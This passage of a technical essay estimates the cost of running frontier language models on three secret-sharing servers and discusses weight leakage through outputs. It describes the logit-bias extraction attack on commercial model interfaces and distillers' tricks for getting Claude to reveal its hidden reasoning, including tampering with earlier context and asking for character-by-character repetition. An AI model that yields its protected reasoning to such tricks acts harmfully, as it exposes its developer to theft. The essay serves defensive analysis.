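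Mixtral has eight sub-networks in each layer and sends each token through two of them. Hiding which two would mean running all eight. In the CrypTen version, the traffic for SiLU was 2.6 times as high for Mixtral as for Llama2-7B, which matches the sizes of the two models if each token went through only two sub-networks. Running all eight would have made it about ten times as high. The parties therefore probably learned which sub-networks each token used, and a service that kept this secret would be slower.

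### How much accuracy is lost

Protected models give slightly different answers from ordinary ones because the servers round numbers and approximate functions. The loss in accuracy is small in systems that keep many digits. PUMA barely changed GPT-2's perplexity, and its BERT scores on three language tests stayed within 0.011 of the ordinary models' scores, where the maximum is 1. Ma and colleagues compared fixed-point with ordinary arithmetic in 13 tests, and the scores changed by −0.25 to +0.59 percentage points.

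Shorter numbers and bolder approximations cost more:

- Ditto raised GPT-2's perplexity from 12.3 to 12.9, or about 5%.
- Mosformer raised it by 2.4% with its shorter numbers and by 0.3% without them.
- SOAL raised perplexity from 5.55 to 5.58 on Llama2-7B, from 6.41 to 6.55 on Mixtral and from 36.25 to 37.50 on GPT-2.

Some systems replace the functions with simpler ones. MPCFormer, for instance, computes 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 instead of GELU. For x = −3 this gives 0.875, while GELU gives almost zero. Cheng and colleagues report a resulting accuracy loss of more than 5%, which further training can partly repair. Replacing normalisation can do even more harm. When Dong and colleagues used a simpler form of it in BERT-base without retraining, the score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing.

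The papers consider retraining a serious drawback because someone who only wants to run a finished model may not have the data for it. This matters less to an owner that wants to hide its own weights, because it has the training data and could choose functions that suit the servers from the start. But the owner would need a separate version of the model for protected use, with its own tests.

In most of the accuracy tests, the model gives a single word or chooses between given answers. In a long answer, a slightly different score can change one token, and everything after it may change too. Dong and colleagues give an example in which PUMA produced the same tokens as the unprotected LLaMA-7B, but one short example is weak evidence about answers of thousands of tokens.

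### Short prompts, single tokens and nearby machines

The tests used prompts of 4 to 1,024 tokens and mostly stopped after the first new token, whereas people who use a chat service often send hundreds or thousands of tokens, including earlier messages and attached documents, and expect hundreds in return. Online time and key size also grow faster than the prompt. In Zhao and Fang's test of SOAL combined with SIGMA's method, lengthening a GPT-2 prompt 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, increased online time 22-fold and key size 28-fold.

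Distance matters at least as much for an owner who wants independent operators. In the journal version, Dong and colleagues recommend placing the three servers with different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They measured LLaMA-7B on machines with a round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds. Light in a glass fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time, so the machines can't have been more than 10 kilometres apart. Data centres owned by rival cloud companies can be that close together, but not if they are in three different countries.

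Ma and colleagues measured their systems on two cards and then calculated how much time a network would add. Their formula adds the computing time, the time to send the data both ways and one round trip per round. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, their figures imply about 1,100 rounds. The measured time of 1.15 seconds rises to a calculated 3.4 seconds on their local network and 9.9 seconds on their wide-area network, which is fast and has a delay of only 4 milliseconds.

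Cheng and colleagues assumed a slower line with ten times the delay. For those conditions, the same formula gives about 81 seconds, with 45 spent waiting and 36 sending data. Mosformer, running on ordinary processors, took 93 seconds online for the same model and conditions. Graphics chips hardly help once the servers are far apart, and an owner gains more from a protocol with fewer rounds and less traffic.

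The tests understate how many prompts a real service could process in a given time, because they mostly run one prompt at a time while a service handles many at once. The servers could send the messages for a hundred prompts together without adding rounds. Each customer would wait just as long, but the machines would be idle less. Traffic, arithmetic and keys would still grow with the number of prompts.

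As noted earlier, Cheng and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that modern large models remain impractical to run this way. The newer results give little reason to revise that conclusion for conversations, in which a person waits for every token. FuseFSS improved on SIGMA by about a fifth on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model much smaller than those whose weights are worth stealing. The conclusion is less clear for work that can wait overnight and needs only a short output, such as sorting documents into categories. A model of 7 billion weights or fewer could do that on three servers today, if the owner thought protecting the weights was worth the expense.

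## What a frontier model would cost

No one appears to have run a frontier-sized model on three servers, so anyone who wants to know the cost has to estimate it. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, divide the running time of a secure computation into three terms:

time ≈ computing + rounds × delay + bytes ÷ bandwidth

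The delay is the time a message takes to get from one server to another. In the three-server protocol, all the messages in a round travel at once, so a round takes one delay. If one server has to wait for another's reply, the exchange takes two delays, one in each direction. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. At 1 gigabit per second, sending a megabyte takes 8 milliseconds.

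Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient stand-in for a frontier model because Meta has published its dimensions, which developers of closed models rarely do. Its own weights are public, so they don't need hiding.

| | LLaMA-7B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 126 |
| Values per token between layers | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activation-function inputs per token and layer | 11,008 | 53,248 |
| Activation-function inputs per token, all layers | 352,256 | 6,709,248 |
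| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,256 |

The largest models have up to a few trillion weights, so hiding one could cost several times as much as the estimates below.

### Memory

Each server holds two 8-byte shares of every weight. A model with 405.8 billion weights would therefore take up 6.5 terabytes on each server, compared with 0.8 terabytes for the ordinary model at 16 bits per weight. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each server would need 82 of them just to hold its shares, or 246 across all three servers. The ordinary model fits on 11. For comparison, each party in World's iris-matching system has eight H100s.

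Compressing the weights to 8 bits or fewer, as many services do, doesn't by itself make the shares smaller. Each share is a random number from the whole 64-bit range, so an 8-bit weight takes up as much space as a 16-bit one once the owner has split it.

The servers also have to store the intermediate values of earlier tokens as shares. Llama 3.1 405B keeps 258,048 of these values per token. At 16 bits per value, a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 5 gigabytes. As shares, it takes up 41 gigabytes on each server, so each customer with a conversation of that length needs about half the memory of an H100 on every server.

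Regenerating some shares from seeds would save memory, but seeds are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of shares.

### Arithmetic on chips built for small numbers

The servers multiply matrices of 64-bit integers. Pentyala and colleagues point out that tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of the computation in AI, speed up products of floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers but not of 32-bit or 64-bit integers.

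*CryptGPU* (2021), a system that uses replicated shares on GPUs, works around this by splitting each 64-bit number into four blocks of 16 bits and multiplying the blocks as floating-point numbers. The method resembles long multiplication by hand. To multiply 100 by 200 mod 256, for example, write them in base 16 as (6, 4) and (12, 8):

- The last digits give 4 × 8 = 32.
- The mixed products give 4 × 12 + 6 × 8 = 96, which counts 16 times, or 1,536.
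- The first digits give 6 × 12, which counts 256 times and so disappears mod 256.

The sum is 1,568, or 32 mod 256, and so is 20,000.

Multiplying two numbers of four blocks each produces 16 block products, six of which disappear in the same way, so *CrypTen* (2021), which uses the same method, needs ten. The results are exact because 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to 2⁵². Each block product is below 2³², so the GPU can add about a million of them before the sum might be rounded. The widest layer of Llama 3.1 405B adds 53,248.

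Each server computes two matrix products, and each of those takes ten block products, so the GPU does 20 multiplications where an ordinary server does one. These multiplications are also slower, because an H100 can do at most about 67 trillion floating-point operations a second at 64 bits, compared with 990 trillion at 16 bits. Each server's matrix work therefore takes about 300 times as much GPU time as the ordinary model's.

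A GPU could use its 8-bit units instead. *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for running genome models on encrypted data, computes exact products modulo 2⁴⁸ on standard 8-bit tensor cores, but its weights are public and so remain small numbers. With secret weights, both factors are random 64-bit numbers. Each has eight bytes, so multiplying them involves 64 byte products, of which 36 affect the result. Because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, the overhead per server would be a factor of about 36, one-eighth of the overhead with floating-point blocks.

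If the chips reach 40% of their top speed and rent for $3 an hour, the matrix work for a million tokens would cost about $1.70 on an ordinary server, $1,500 on three servers with the floating-point method and $190 on three servers with the 8-bit method. A real system would cost more because these figures leave out the nonlinear functions. FuseFSS, the two-server system described earlier, took 0.14 seconds per token of a 64-token LLaMA-7B prompt. The frontier model has 19 times as many activation-function inputs, and scaling by that ratio gives about 2.7 seconds per token on each server, more than four times the time assumed in the floating-point estimate.

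### Traffic for one token

In tests by Dong and colleagues, LLaMA-7B needed about 0.22 gigabytes of traffic per token, or 224 terabytes per million tokens. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of activation-function inputs, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 4.3 gigabytes per token, or 4,300 terabytes per million.

This calculation has two weak points. First, the published tables give one traffic figure per run without indicating whether it covers one server or all three. Second, the scaling is questionable because LLaMA-7B has nearly ten times as many activation-function inputs per token as the smallest GPT-2 but needed only about twice the traffic.

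A separate estimate can come from counting the messages in the protocol:

- The matrix products, together with one multiplication between two sets of activations in each layer, produce 26.6 million numbers per token. Each server sends 8 bytes for the multiplication and up to 8 more for truncation, which comes to 0.43 gigabytes.
- If the activation function follows the same recipe as GELU, each input takes about 200 bytes per server: 72 for three comparisons, 64 for four multiplications, and the rest for truncation and for selecting the right formula. For 6.7 million inputs, that is 1.34 gigabytes.

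The total is 1.8 gigabytes per server, or 5.3 gigabytes for all three. The same count for LLaMA-7B gives 0.1 gigabytes per server, or 0.29 for all three. The measured 0.22 is closer to the three-server total, so Dong and colleagues probably counted all the servers together. If so, the figure of 4.3 gigabytes per token, or 1.4 per server, is about right for short texts. If they counted only one server, the true total would be three times as high.

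Longer texts require much more traffic because of softmax. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads in each of its 126 layers, so each new token produces 16,128 attention scores for every earlier token. At roughly 180 bytes per score, each server sends another 2.9 megabytes for every earlier token. After about 600 tokens, softmax accounts for as much traffic as everything else combined. With 1,000 earlier tokens, total traffic across the three servers rises from 5.3 to 14 gigabytes per new token.

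All of this is for semi-honest servers. Checks against cheating would add to it.

### The bill for data transfer

If the servers run in three different clouds, every message between them leaves a cloud, and cloud companies charge for outgoing data. AWS has long listed a price of $0.09 per gigabyte for data sent to the internet, falling to $0.05 for the largest volumes. At $0.05, the traffic for a million tokens would cost about $11,000 with LLaMA-7B and about $210,000 with Llama 3.1 405B.

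Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. This allows only a rough comparison, because the price includes Anthropic's margin and the model's size is not public. Even so, to keep the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B below $20 per million tokens, an owner would have to pay less than half a cent per terabyte, about 1/10,000 of the lowest list price of $50.

Large customers negotiate discounts, and companies can rent private lines between clouds for less. Even a 90% discount would leave a bill of $21,000 per million tokens. Putting all three servers in one building and connecting them with the operators' own cables would avoid charges by the gigabyte. Large AI clusters commonly give each accelerator its own 400-gigabit connection, and four of these per server could carry the traffic for about 140 tokens a second. At that rate, floating-point arithmetic becomes the limit, and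 the cost falls to the $1,500 or more per million tokens estimated for computing.

### Distance against independence

The more rounds of communication a protocol needs, the more the distance between servers slows it down. Cheng and colleagues counted 5,278 rounds for the original 2017 transformer, with protection against a cheating server. That comes to 179 rounds per attention step, 25 per feed-forward step and 58 per normalisation. A layer of a model like Llama has one attention step, one feed-forward step and two normalisations, which makes 320 rounds. A model with 126 such layers therefore needs about 40,000 rounds per token.

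Protocols that prepare more material in advance need fewer rounds. The figures for FuseFSS on BERT-base imply about 1,100 rounds for 12 layers. At the same number of rounds per layer, a 126-layer model would need about 11,600.

| Delay | Longest possible distance | Waiting per token, 40,320 rounds | Waiting per token, 11,600 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 20 km | 4 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 ms | 200 km | 40 s | 12 s |
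| 40 ms | 8,000 km | 27 min | 8 min |

These distances are for a straight glass fibre. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds its own delay, so the servers would have to be closer together. At 0.1 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens would require 10 to 34 minutes of waiting, not counting time for computing or sending data. At 40 milliseconds, the wait would be between two and a half and nine days.

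An owner who wants an answer within minutes therefore has to put the servers in the same building or neighbouring ones. This undermines the reason for having three, because the operators would again share a landlord and a government. Using separate buildings a few kilometres apart would avoid the shared landlord with little loss of speed, but the operators would still share a government.

With a delay of 1 millisecond between servers, the sites could be in different countries. Near the point where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet, for example, three sites could be in three countries and well within 200 kilometres of one another. This would put the servers under three legal systems, which could help an owner worried about a foreign state, although these countries are close allies whose intelligence services might cooperate. Each token would take 12 to 40 seconds, and the owner would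 also have to pay for sending data between sites.

### Serving many customers at once

Ordinary providers keep prices down by batching, or handling many conversations together. With three servers, batching spreads the communication rounds over all the conversations but doesn't reduce the traffic per token.

Suppose the servers are 1 millisecond apart and have 10-gigabit connections. Each server needs about 1.1 seconds to send its 1.4 gigabytes for one token, and the rounds take 40 seconds. With 35 conversations in the batch, sending the data takes about as long as waiting for the rounds. Adding more conversations delays every customer's next token, and the service can't produce more than about 0.9 tokens a second across all customers, however large the batch is.

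Batching makes long distances between servers tolerable when results can wait overnight. For example, three servers on different continents, with 100-gigabit connections between them, could sort documents into categories. Each server could send 450 terabytes in ten hours, enough for roughly 150 documents of 1,000 tokens each, including the traffic for softmax. At $0.05 per gigabyte, the three servers' traffic would cost about $67,000, or more than $400 per document.

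### Mixture-of-experts models

Hiding a mixture-of-experts model would take even more computation than the number of weights it uses for each token suggests. Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for each token, because a small network called the router picks a few of the sub-networks, or experts. Running every expert would hide the router's choice, but it takes about 21 times as much linear computation, which removes the savings that experts are meant to provide.

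The choice of experts is worth hiding because it reveals a lot about the text. *CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the tenth layer of DeepSeekMoE, experts 3 and 60 are used especially often for mathematics. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) examines recovering private prompts from leaked expert choices, and recommends treating records of those choices as sensitive.

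Zhou and colleagues hide which experts process each token by giving every expert the same number of tokens. If a model sends each token to 4 of 60 experts, a prompt of 150 tokens gives each expert 10 tokens on average, so every expert processes exactly 10. An expert with too few tokens receives filler, and one with too many drops those for which the router was least confident. Dropping tokens at random reduced accuracy by up to 7%, but with this rule the models kept 99.2% of their original accuracy. The method ran 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than sending every token through every expert.

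This works for prompts but not for an answer to a single customer, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. Each expert then receives a fifteenth of a token on average, but the quota can't be less than one, so all 60 experts run. Combining conversations would help because one run of all 60 experts can serve several tokens, though the full saving would require 15 conversations. One customer's token could then lose its place to another's, so the quality of an answer would depend on who else was using the service.

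*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects the expert before running any of them. The router's choice is a hidden list with a 1 for the chosen expert and zeros for the rest. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds the results, which produces an encrypted copy of the chosen expert. It then runs only that copy. In tests on models that use one expert per token, a model 63 times larger took only 15.2 times as long.

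Both systems have two parties, a client and a server that holds the weights in plain form, so they don't hide the weights from whoever runs that server. Moving the *SecMoE* method to three servers would be difficult. Its server can select an expert without exchanging messages for each weight because it holds the weights in plain form. If the weights were shared among three servers, each server would have to send one number for every weight in the selected expert. If most of Mistral Large 4's 49 billion active weights belong to experts, each server would send up to 390 gigabytes per token.

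Replicated shares should allow a method that sends less data, though nobody seems to have tested it. The servers could multiply the token's activations, instead of the weights, by the hidden zeros and ones, so that the chosen expert receives the real values and the others receive zeros. Each server would multiply these inputs by all the experts' weights and add up the results before sending anything, so the activation function would need to run only once per chosen expert. The servers would have to repeat the selection before the expert's second matrix, but this would take 8 bytes per value for each expert, compared with about 200 for an activation function. The method would save most of the extra traffic but none of the arithmetic, because the servers would still multiply by all 1.05 trillion weights.

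An owner who cares only about the weights could let the servers see the routing and avoid the 21-fold overhead. Customers would lose much of their privacy, and the operators would learn something about the model, since routing can reveal what the experts specialise in, as Zhou and colleagues note. It is unclear how much a server could learn about the weights themselves, particularly if its operator opens a customer account and chooses the prompts. As a compromise, *CipherGenome* pads the work in each layer, which reduced what the routing revealed to near chance.

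### Which costs could fall

Computing has the most room for improvement. Besides using the 8-bit units, an owner could train the model to work with 8-bit weights and activations. The sum of 53,248 products of such numbers fits in 32 bits, so the servers could use 32-bit shares for the matrix products. That would halve the memory and traffic for these products and reduce the number of byte products from 36 to 10. However, truncation methods that take few messages need many spare bits to keep large errors rare, so the servers would need a more exact method, which takes more messages.

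Protocols with fewer rounds often have to send more data. FuseFSS needs far fewer rounds than the system by Cheng and colleagues, but its keys for LLaMA-7B are 2.1 gigabytes per token at a prompt length of 64, about nine times the traffic that Dong and colleagues measured. If the dealer that supplies the keys is in another cloud, the owner pays for the transfer.

Speculative decoding, which ordinary services already use, also saves rounds. A small model on the client's side predicts the next few tokens, and the servers check all the predictions in one pass. If four predictions are right, the customer waits for one set of rounds instead of four, but every wrong prediction wastes several gigabytes of traffic.

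Owners can also adapt the model to the protocol. Pentyala and colleagues designed a model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins while using as few secret nonlinear operations as possible. It is less than a quarter of the size of the reference model, and two servers with GPUs needed under 10 milliseconds per prediction on average. In that test, the weights were public and only the drug was secret. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses a hidden router to choose the smallest suitable model for each input, which made inference on small language models 1.95 times faster. Secretly fetching one of several frontier-sized models would move terabytes of data for every request, so at that scale the owner would have to let the operators see which model was in use.

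None of this would bring the cost of traffic between clouds down to ordinary inference prices. Even if the nonlinear functions and truncation needed no communication and the servers used 32-bit shares throughout, each of the three servers would still have to send 4 bytes for each of the 26.6 million multiplication results. That adds up to 0.32 gigabytes per token. At $0.05 per gigabyte, a million tokens would cost $16,000, about 800 times the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. An owner who insists on separate clouds would need much cheaper connections as well as better protocols, and the delay would still grow with the distance between the clouds.

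## What the model's answers give away

Even when all three servers are honest and the protocol is flawless, the client receives an answer that depends on the weights. Secure multiparty computation guarantees that the parties learn nothing beyond the agreed output, but it doesn't limit what they can work out from that output. Suppose the hidden model multiplies its input by a single weight, 7. A client could send 1 and receive the weight itself without any fault in the protocol, because 7 is the correct answer.

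Dong and colleagues leave such attacks outside the scope of PUMA but mention differential privacy as a possible remedy. That technique adds enough noise to limit what a model reveals about any single record in its training data. It isn't designed to stop people from learning what the model can do.

A model's answers leak information about its weights even on an ordinary server, but a careless three-server design can make the leak worse. PUMA's client, for example, receives the scores for the whole vocabulary. Commercial services reveal much less, yet what they revealed in 2024 was enough for researchers to copy part of a model.

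### Reading the last layer from the scores

The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden vector, the list of values computed by the earlier layers, by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the scores, also called logits. There are usually far more scores than hidden values (128,256 against 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B), so the scores can't vary independently of one another. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to copy the last layer of commercial models through their public interfaces.

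Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two values. The client sends three prompts, which produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1).

| Token | Weights | Scores for prompt 1 | Scores for prompt 2 | Scores for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The client sees only the scores. It notices that the scores for prompt 3 are those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2, and that the scores for any further prompt are also a combination of those for prompts 1 and 2. The table of scores therefore has only two independent columns (it has rank 2), so the hidden vector must have two values.

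The client also learns most of the layer. The first two columns of scores form a table with the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). As in the real weights, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B. The table is the weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G, which contains the two hidden vectors. Further prompts would never reveal G, because a model with WG as its last layer would give identical answers if its earlier layers produced hidden vectors adjusted to match. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 100,000 outputs, G has 16.8 million unknown numbers, equal to about 4% of the layer's 410 million weights.

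Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is ever an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. Patterns that come from the model are much stronger than those that come from rounding, so the width is the number of patterns before the sharp drop in strength. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of strong patterns rose with every query until it levelled off at 2,048. The method found the width of five of six open models to within one dimension. For the smallest GPT-2 it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model's hidden vectors effectively use only 757 dimensions.

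Commercial services gave only the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, but they let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four unlikely tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that normally ranked first. If a token with a bias of 100 then has a log-probability 93 higher than the unbiased token's, its original score was 7 lower. By working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, an attacker gets the complete list of scores.

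| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when it used log-probabilities and biases together, so a provider can forbid the combination. An attacker can still recover the scores with biases alone, by adjusting them until a token only just becomes the model's top choice. This took as few as 3.7 queries per score.

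The loss to OpenAI was small. In a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the last layer holds about half a percent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered and no obvious way to recover earlier layers, which are separated by nonlinear functions.

A client of a service built like PUMA would need no biases, because the service returns a complete list of scores with each new token. For a model with a width of 16,384, 33 answers of 500 tokens would contain enough lists to copy the last layer. To prevent this, the servers can find the highest score themselves, with the same pairwise comparisons they use for softmax, and send the client only the winning token. For 128,256 scores, this takes 17 stages of comparisons and adds only about 3 megabytes per server to the 1.4 gigabytes estimated earlier for each token. Services normally pick tokens with some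 randomness, which the servers could reproduce by adding hidden random numbers to the scores before comparing them.

### Why exact copies stop at small networks

Researchers have copied whole networks through their answers, but only small ones. Most of these attacks work by finding bends in the network's output. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a network that computes 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) outputs zero up to x = 2, and then its output rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who tries many inputs finds the bend at 2, which is 4 ÷ 2, and the slope of 6, which is 3 × 2.

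These two numbers don't determine the original weights, because 6 × ReLU(x − 2) has the same bend and slope as the original network. But the two networks give the same answer to every input, so the attacker doesn't need to know which is the original. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the goal of such attacks as recovering an equivalent network, one that agrees with the original on all inputs. In larger networks, every neuron produces bends. The attacker uses them to reconstruct the first layer, then uses that layer to control what reaches the second, and so on.

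This line of work began with attackers who could see a two-layer network's gradients, meaning how fast its output changes with each input. In 2020, researchers showed that an attacker can estimate the gradients by changing an input very slightly and comparing the answers. Between 2020 and 2023 others extended the method to deeper networks, but Carlini and colleagues still described the typical target as a network with three layers and 100 neurons. They gave five reasons why the attacks don't work on commercial language models:

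- The input consists of tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount.
- Language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, which have no sharp bends.
- The attacks can't handle attention, normalisation and other parts of a language model.
- The models are orders of magnitude larger than any network the attacks have recovered.
- Services give their outputs with limited precision.

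Cryptographers have since worked on several of these obstacles. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented an extraction attack on networks with non-linear activations. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) deals with attackers who see only the winning label, not the scores, although Ito, Miura and Todo have questioned whether the running time of such attacks stays manageable as networks grow. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require knowing the network's layout in advance, and neither does *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), which covers convolutional networks, used mostly for images. Kurian and Aysu proposed training networks to resist extraction, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering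 in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on their method.

No one appears to have extracted a complete transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from its answers alone. Even with a perfect method, the number of weights would be a serious obstacle. One token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, while 405.8 billion weights of 16 bits each contain 6.5 trillion bits. An attacker who received only tokens would need at least 380 billion to recover every bit, or about 95 billion if 4 bits per weight were enough.

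A three-server design can accidentally remove one of the obstacles by letting a client change the input by tiny amounts. PUMA's servers do a lot of work to turn each hidden token number into a list of 0s with a single 1, so a designer might let the client send the list instead. But the servers can't see what is in the list, so a client could enter 0.999 for one token and 0.001 for another. To prevent this, the servers would have to check every list or make the lists themselves.

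### Learning from the answers

Distillation is a much more practical way to copy a model, because it doesn't require recovering the weights. The copier writes prompts for the tasks it wants its model to do, such as fixing bugs, and collects the original model's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model on these examples.

Training adjusts the copier's model, called the student, until it assigns high probabilities to the original's answers. If the student gives the next token of an answer a probability of 20%, its penalty for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training nudges the weights to reduce the penalty, which falls to 0.51 when the probability reaches 60%. The copier repeats this for every token in millions of answers. The student learns faster if the copier also has the probabilities the original assigned to all the other tokens, which is another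 reason not to give clients the scores.

The original model can also grade answers that the student writes, and the student is then trained to write answers that get better grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

The resulting model has its own architecture and weights. It may match the original on the tasks the distiller asked about and be much weaker on others. Carlini and colleagues call this copying for accuracy, as opposed to copying for fidelity, which aims to match the original's answer to every input. A distiller also needs a reasonably good model to start from, many accelerators, and people who know how to train models. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse.

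Measuring how much ability distillation transfers would require training two copies of the same student model, one with the original model's answers and one without, and comparing them. The public accounts of recent distillation campaigns don't report such a comparison, so they reveal more about how much the distillers took than about how much ability their models gained.

### The campaigns of 2026

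In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request data traced to individual researchers |
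| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers that control many accounts and mix the distillers' requests with other customers' requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

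OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a letter to a US House committee. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes a move from collecting reasoning to "multi-stage pipelines" that also generate, clean and rank training data. Google has joined the two companies in arguing that distillation lets rivals catch up faster and more cheaply, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

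In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the warning mentioned earlier, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also states that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Part of the advisory's chronology can't be right, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

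Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations. Others accept that the campaigns took place but question their importance. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicts that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges will have a negligible effect on its next model, and suggests that a small team collected them without most of the company knowing. It describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader. Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware both note that American developers have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

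The volumes support Interconnects' distinction. If exchanges averaged 2,000 output tokens, which is only a guess, DeepSeek collected 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion. At Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost about $640,000. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million. Collecting answers therefore costs far less than developing a leading model, though the distiller still has to pay for its own training.

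### Making copying harder

Limiting requests per account does little to stop distillers with so many accounts. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted come to about 670 per account, fewer than many genuine customers make. Identity checks make new accounts more expensive, but the resellers use false identities and stolen payment methods, and by October their networks controlled hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

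Anthropic has concentrated on hiding Claude's reasoning, the most valuable material for a distiller. Its interface returns the reasoning encrypted, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found a way around this by changing the earlier part of a conversation, which, as *Preserved thinking* explains, could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the same earlier messages, instructions and tools. If anything has changed, the request fails or Claude answers without the old reasoning. For some models the rule covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. It also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

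Distillers can also ask for the reasoning directly, for example by telling Claude to repeat it character by character. One laboratory tried 12,000 requests with a different trick in each. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and suspicious, to catch such attempts. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours, and says it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests.

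These are Anthropic's own early figures, and outsiders can't check them. But the company also said in CNN Chile that it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and that it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, switched to an older Claude model and another developer's model when the safeguards spoiled the data it was collecting from Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware reports that distillers also buy records of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. No check on requests can catch those, because the original customers did nothing unusual.

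The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that those answers make poor training material. This would hurt genuine customers suspected by mistake, and the agencies note that distillers already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

Three servers could withhold the model's reasoning from the client more thoroughly than encryption does. They can keep the reasoning tokens in shares from one step to the next and reveal only the tokens of the final answer. The client would never receive the reasoning in any form, so it would have nothing to send back and could not tamper with the context. But a client could still ask the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, and the servers would need a classifier to detect this.

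### Who reads the prompts

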